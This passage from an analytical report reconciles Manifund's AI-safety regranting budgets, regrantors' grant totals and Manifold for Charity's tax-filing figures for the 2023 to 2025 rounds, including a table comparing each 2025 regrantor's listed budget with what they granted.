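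Early in the round, Manifund reported that it had committed $670,000, about a third of its initial $1.9 million budget, and had received 60 funding requests in a month. It thought then that it could productively distribute another $1 million immediately. But the large regrantors later slowed down and left much of their pool unspent until late December. Manifund did not publish the unspent amount.

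Dan Hendrycks, Evan Hubinger and Adam Gleave then used up their remaining budgets with the last-minute recommendations that pushed the round over its limit. Manifund had to turn down two applicants and apologized to them for possibly raising false hopes.

Manifund was glad that all the money had gone to projects, but it doubted that the best opportunities had happened to appear at the end of the year. It thought regrantors could probably have found slightly better projects earlier, or funded the same ones sooner. It blamed the budgets' expiration date for giving them a reason to wait.

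The 2025 round had no comparable rush. Regrantors granted $207,000 in December 2025, about a tenth of the total, and only $42,000 in June 2026, the round's last month. The busiest month was February 2026, with $372,000, more than half of it from one grant by Neel Nanda. Nanda made two more grants that summer, so the end of the round doesn't seem to have been a hard deadline.

### The 2024 remainder

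The estimate of $1.2 million for 2024 came from Manifund's overall budget. Subtracting the grants for 2023 ($1.92 million) and 2025 ($1.98 million) from the $5.1 million granted to date also gives $1.2 million. This second estimate is more reliable because it doesn't mix budgets with grants, though the two estimates aren't independent. Both are about $300,000 below the $1.5 million that Manifund had planned for 2024.

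The simplest explanation is that donors gave less than Manifund had hoped and the round was smaller.

Another possibility is that regrantors did have $1.5 million and carried some of it into 2025. A possible sign of this is that Ryan Kidd granted about $65,000 in April 2025 although he was not among the ten regrantors announced that spring. But even if every April grant used old money, those grants would account for only $143,000. New money also seems to explain the whole 2025 budget. The $2.25 million raised for that round, less 5% for Manifund's costs, is $2.14 million, which matches the dashboard's $2.1 million. Adding $300,000 in leftover money would have brought the budget to about $2.4 million, unless Manifund had already counted that money in the $2.25 million.

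Grants made around New Year do little to explain why the 2024 round fell short of the plan. The largest is Hendrycks's $190,000 grant, dated January 2024. If the 2023 total includes it, grants dated 2024 come to about $1.4 million, close to the plan, but the $190,000 would still have come from the 2023 round. If the 2023 total leaves it out, the 2024 round shrinks to about $1.0 million. Other grants that straddle the two years are smaller. For instance, Becker and Hubinger gave ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, $38,000 between September 2023 and August 2024.

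Regrantors were probably still active in 2024 despite the lower total. In its 2023 review, Manifund credited the large regrantors with supporting 15 grants and the small ones with 41. If the dashboard counts grants in the same way, about 130 of the 185 earlier grants date from 2024 and averaged roughly $9,000, compared with $34,000 in 2023.

Manifund's home page lists $5.64 million sent through regrantors, about $540,000 more than the dashboard. Using that total would raise 2024 to about $1.7 million, above the plan. Manifund doesn't explain the difference, but the home page total may include money from outside the yearly rounds, such as the 2024 "micro-regranting program" that gave people $500 each to invest in impact certificates, although sums that small would explain very little. The dashboard is the better source because it lists individual grants, and at least for 2025 they add up to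 the total shown.

### 2025 grants against budgets

The table compares the budgets that Manifund listed in January 2026 with what each regrantor granted over the whole round. The grant totals are sums of the rounded amounts on the dashboard.

| Regrantor | Budget listed in January 2026 | Granted, April 2025 to June 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | $350,000 | $450,000 | +$100,000 |
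| Joel Becker | $200,000 | $351,000 | +$151,000 |
| Gavin Leech | $150,000 | $168,000 | +$18,000 |
| Richard Ngo | $125,000 | $120,000 | −$5,000 |
| Ethan Perez | $125,000 | $110,000 | −$15,000 |
| Ryan Kidd | $100,000 | $215,000 | +$115,000 |
| Alexandra Bates | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0 |
| Thomas Larsen | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0 |
| Lauren Mangla | $100,000 | $100,000 | 0 |
| Marcus Abramovitch | $100,000 | $95,000 | −$5,000 |
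| Marius Hobbhahn | $100,000 | $83,000 | −$17,000 |
| Tamay Besiroglu | $100,000 | 0 | −$100,000 |
| Lisa Thiergart | $100,000 | 0 | −$100,000 |

These 13 people granted about $1.89 million, $140,000 more than their combined budgets. Austin Chen gave nearly all of the remaining $92,000, in 30 grants. Two regrantors from 2023, Nuño Sempere and Isaak Freeman, gave $100 each.

Four people granted more than their listed budgets, by about $380,000 in total, so they must have had other money. Becker had granted $201,000 by the end of January 2026, and Longterm Wiki's copy of the budget list from March 20 still shows his budget as $200,000. In April he gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, so he must have received about $150,000 more at around that time.

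It is harder to tell when Nanda received his extra money. His $200,000 grant to Forethought in February brought his total grants to about $412,000, but the March list still showed a budget of $350,000. A copy of Manifund's *Neel Nanda* profile page from about November 2026 shows another $20,400 in grants since the dashboard copy and $69,225 unspent. Altogether he had about $540,000 to grant, $190,000 more than his listed budget. Some of it may have come from outside Manifund's general pool, since anyone can donate to his budget through his profile page.

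Kidd had granted $154,000 by the end of December, a month before Manifund listed his budget as $100,000. Either the list gave starting budgets for some people or he was also spending money left from an earlier round.

For other regrantors, the listed budget looks like a real limit. When Hobbhahn gave $25,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure in December 2025, he wrote that this was about half of what he had left. He had already granted about $41,000, so his total budget was roughly $91,000, fairly close to the listed $100,000.

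Manifund probably did not need new donors to pay for the increases. It had raised $500,000 more than the listed budgets, and it could reuse money assigned to people who weren't making grants. It seems to have reused at least some of the $200,000 listed for Besiroglu and Thiergart. The budget rounds to $2.1 million, so it was at most $2.15 million, and no more than about $170,000 was unspent in July 2026. Roughly $90,000 of that was probably Nanda's.

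### Why the tax filings can't settle the totals

Manifold for Charity's giving in 2024 appears on Grantable, a website for people seeking grants, as $1.6 million, down 16% from the year before. That is close to the $1.5 million planned for regranting, but the resemblance is accidental. The $1.6 million covers only 24 grants to US organizations. In the filing data on Siviq, total grants for 2024 are almost twice as large:

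| Recipients | Grants paid in 2024 |
|---|---|
| US organizations | $1,577,660 |
| US individuals | $1,126,055 |
| Recipients abroad | $416,488 |
| Total | $3,120,203 |

Total grants rose by 25%, from $2.49 million in 2023. Leaving out individuals is a serious mistake because the program often funds independent researchers. Kindora makes a similar mistake by describing the charity as not funding individuals.

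The full total doesn't isolate regranting either, since the filing lists the program with $42,083 in expenses and no grants. Five of the largest grants to US organizations, at $100,000 each, went to work unrelated to AI safety, including a pandemic response team and a school of economics in Zanzibar. About $800,000 went to AI safety organizations, but this includes the $190,000 from Hendrycks and probably some crowdfunded money. The filing doesn't name the individuals who received grants, so their $1.13 million can't be sorted by program. The accounts behind these figures were unaudited.

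The 2023 payments have a different problem because they include $827,333 of SFF money that passed through the charity to Manifold Markets. The 2024 filing lists an unusual grant of $1,241,000 from an unnamed donor in June 2023 for general support of Manifold Markets. Two thirds of that is $827,333, and the remaining $413,667 matches the roughly $400,000 that Manifund said it had received from SFF. The filing shows another $1.66 million in contributions for 2023, enough to include donor D's full $1.5 million.

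Excluding the payment to Manifold Markets, the charity paid out $1.66 million in 2023 across all its programs. That is about $250,000 less than regrantors alone granted that year, because some recipients had not yet withdrawn their money. The filings match the grants much more closely for individual projects. Kindora lists $144,650 paid for the Timaeus project, compared with $143,200 from regrantors, and $400,100 for the computing costs that Leopold Aschenbrenner covered with his $400,000.
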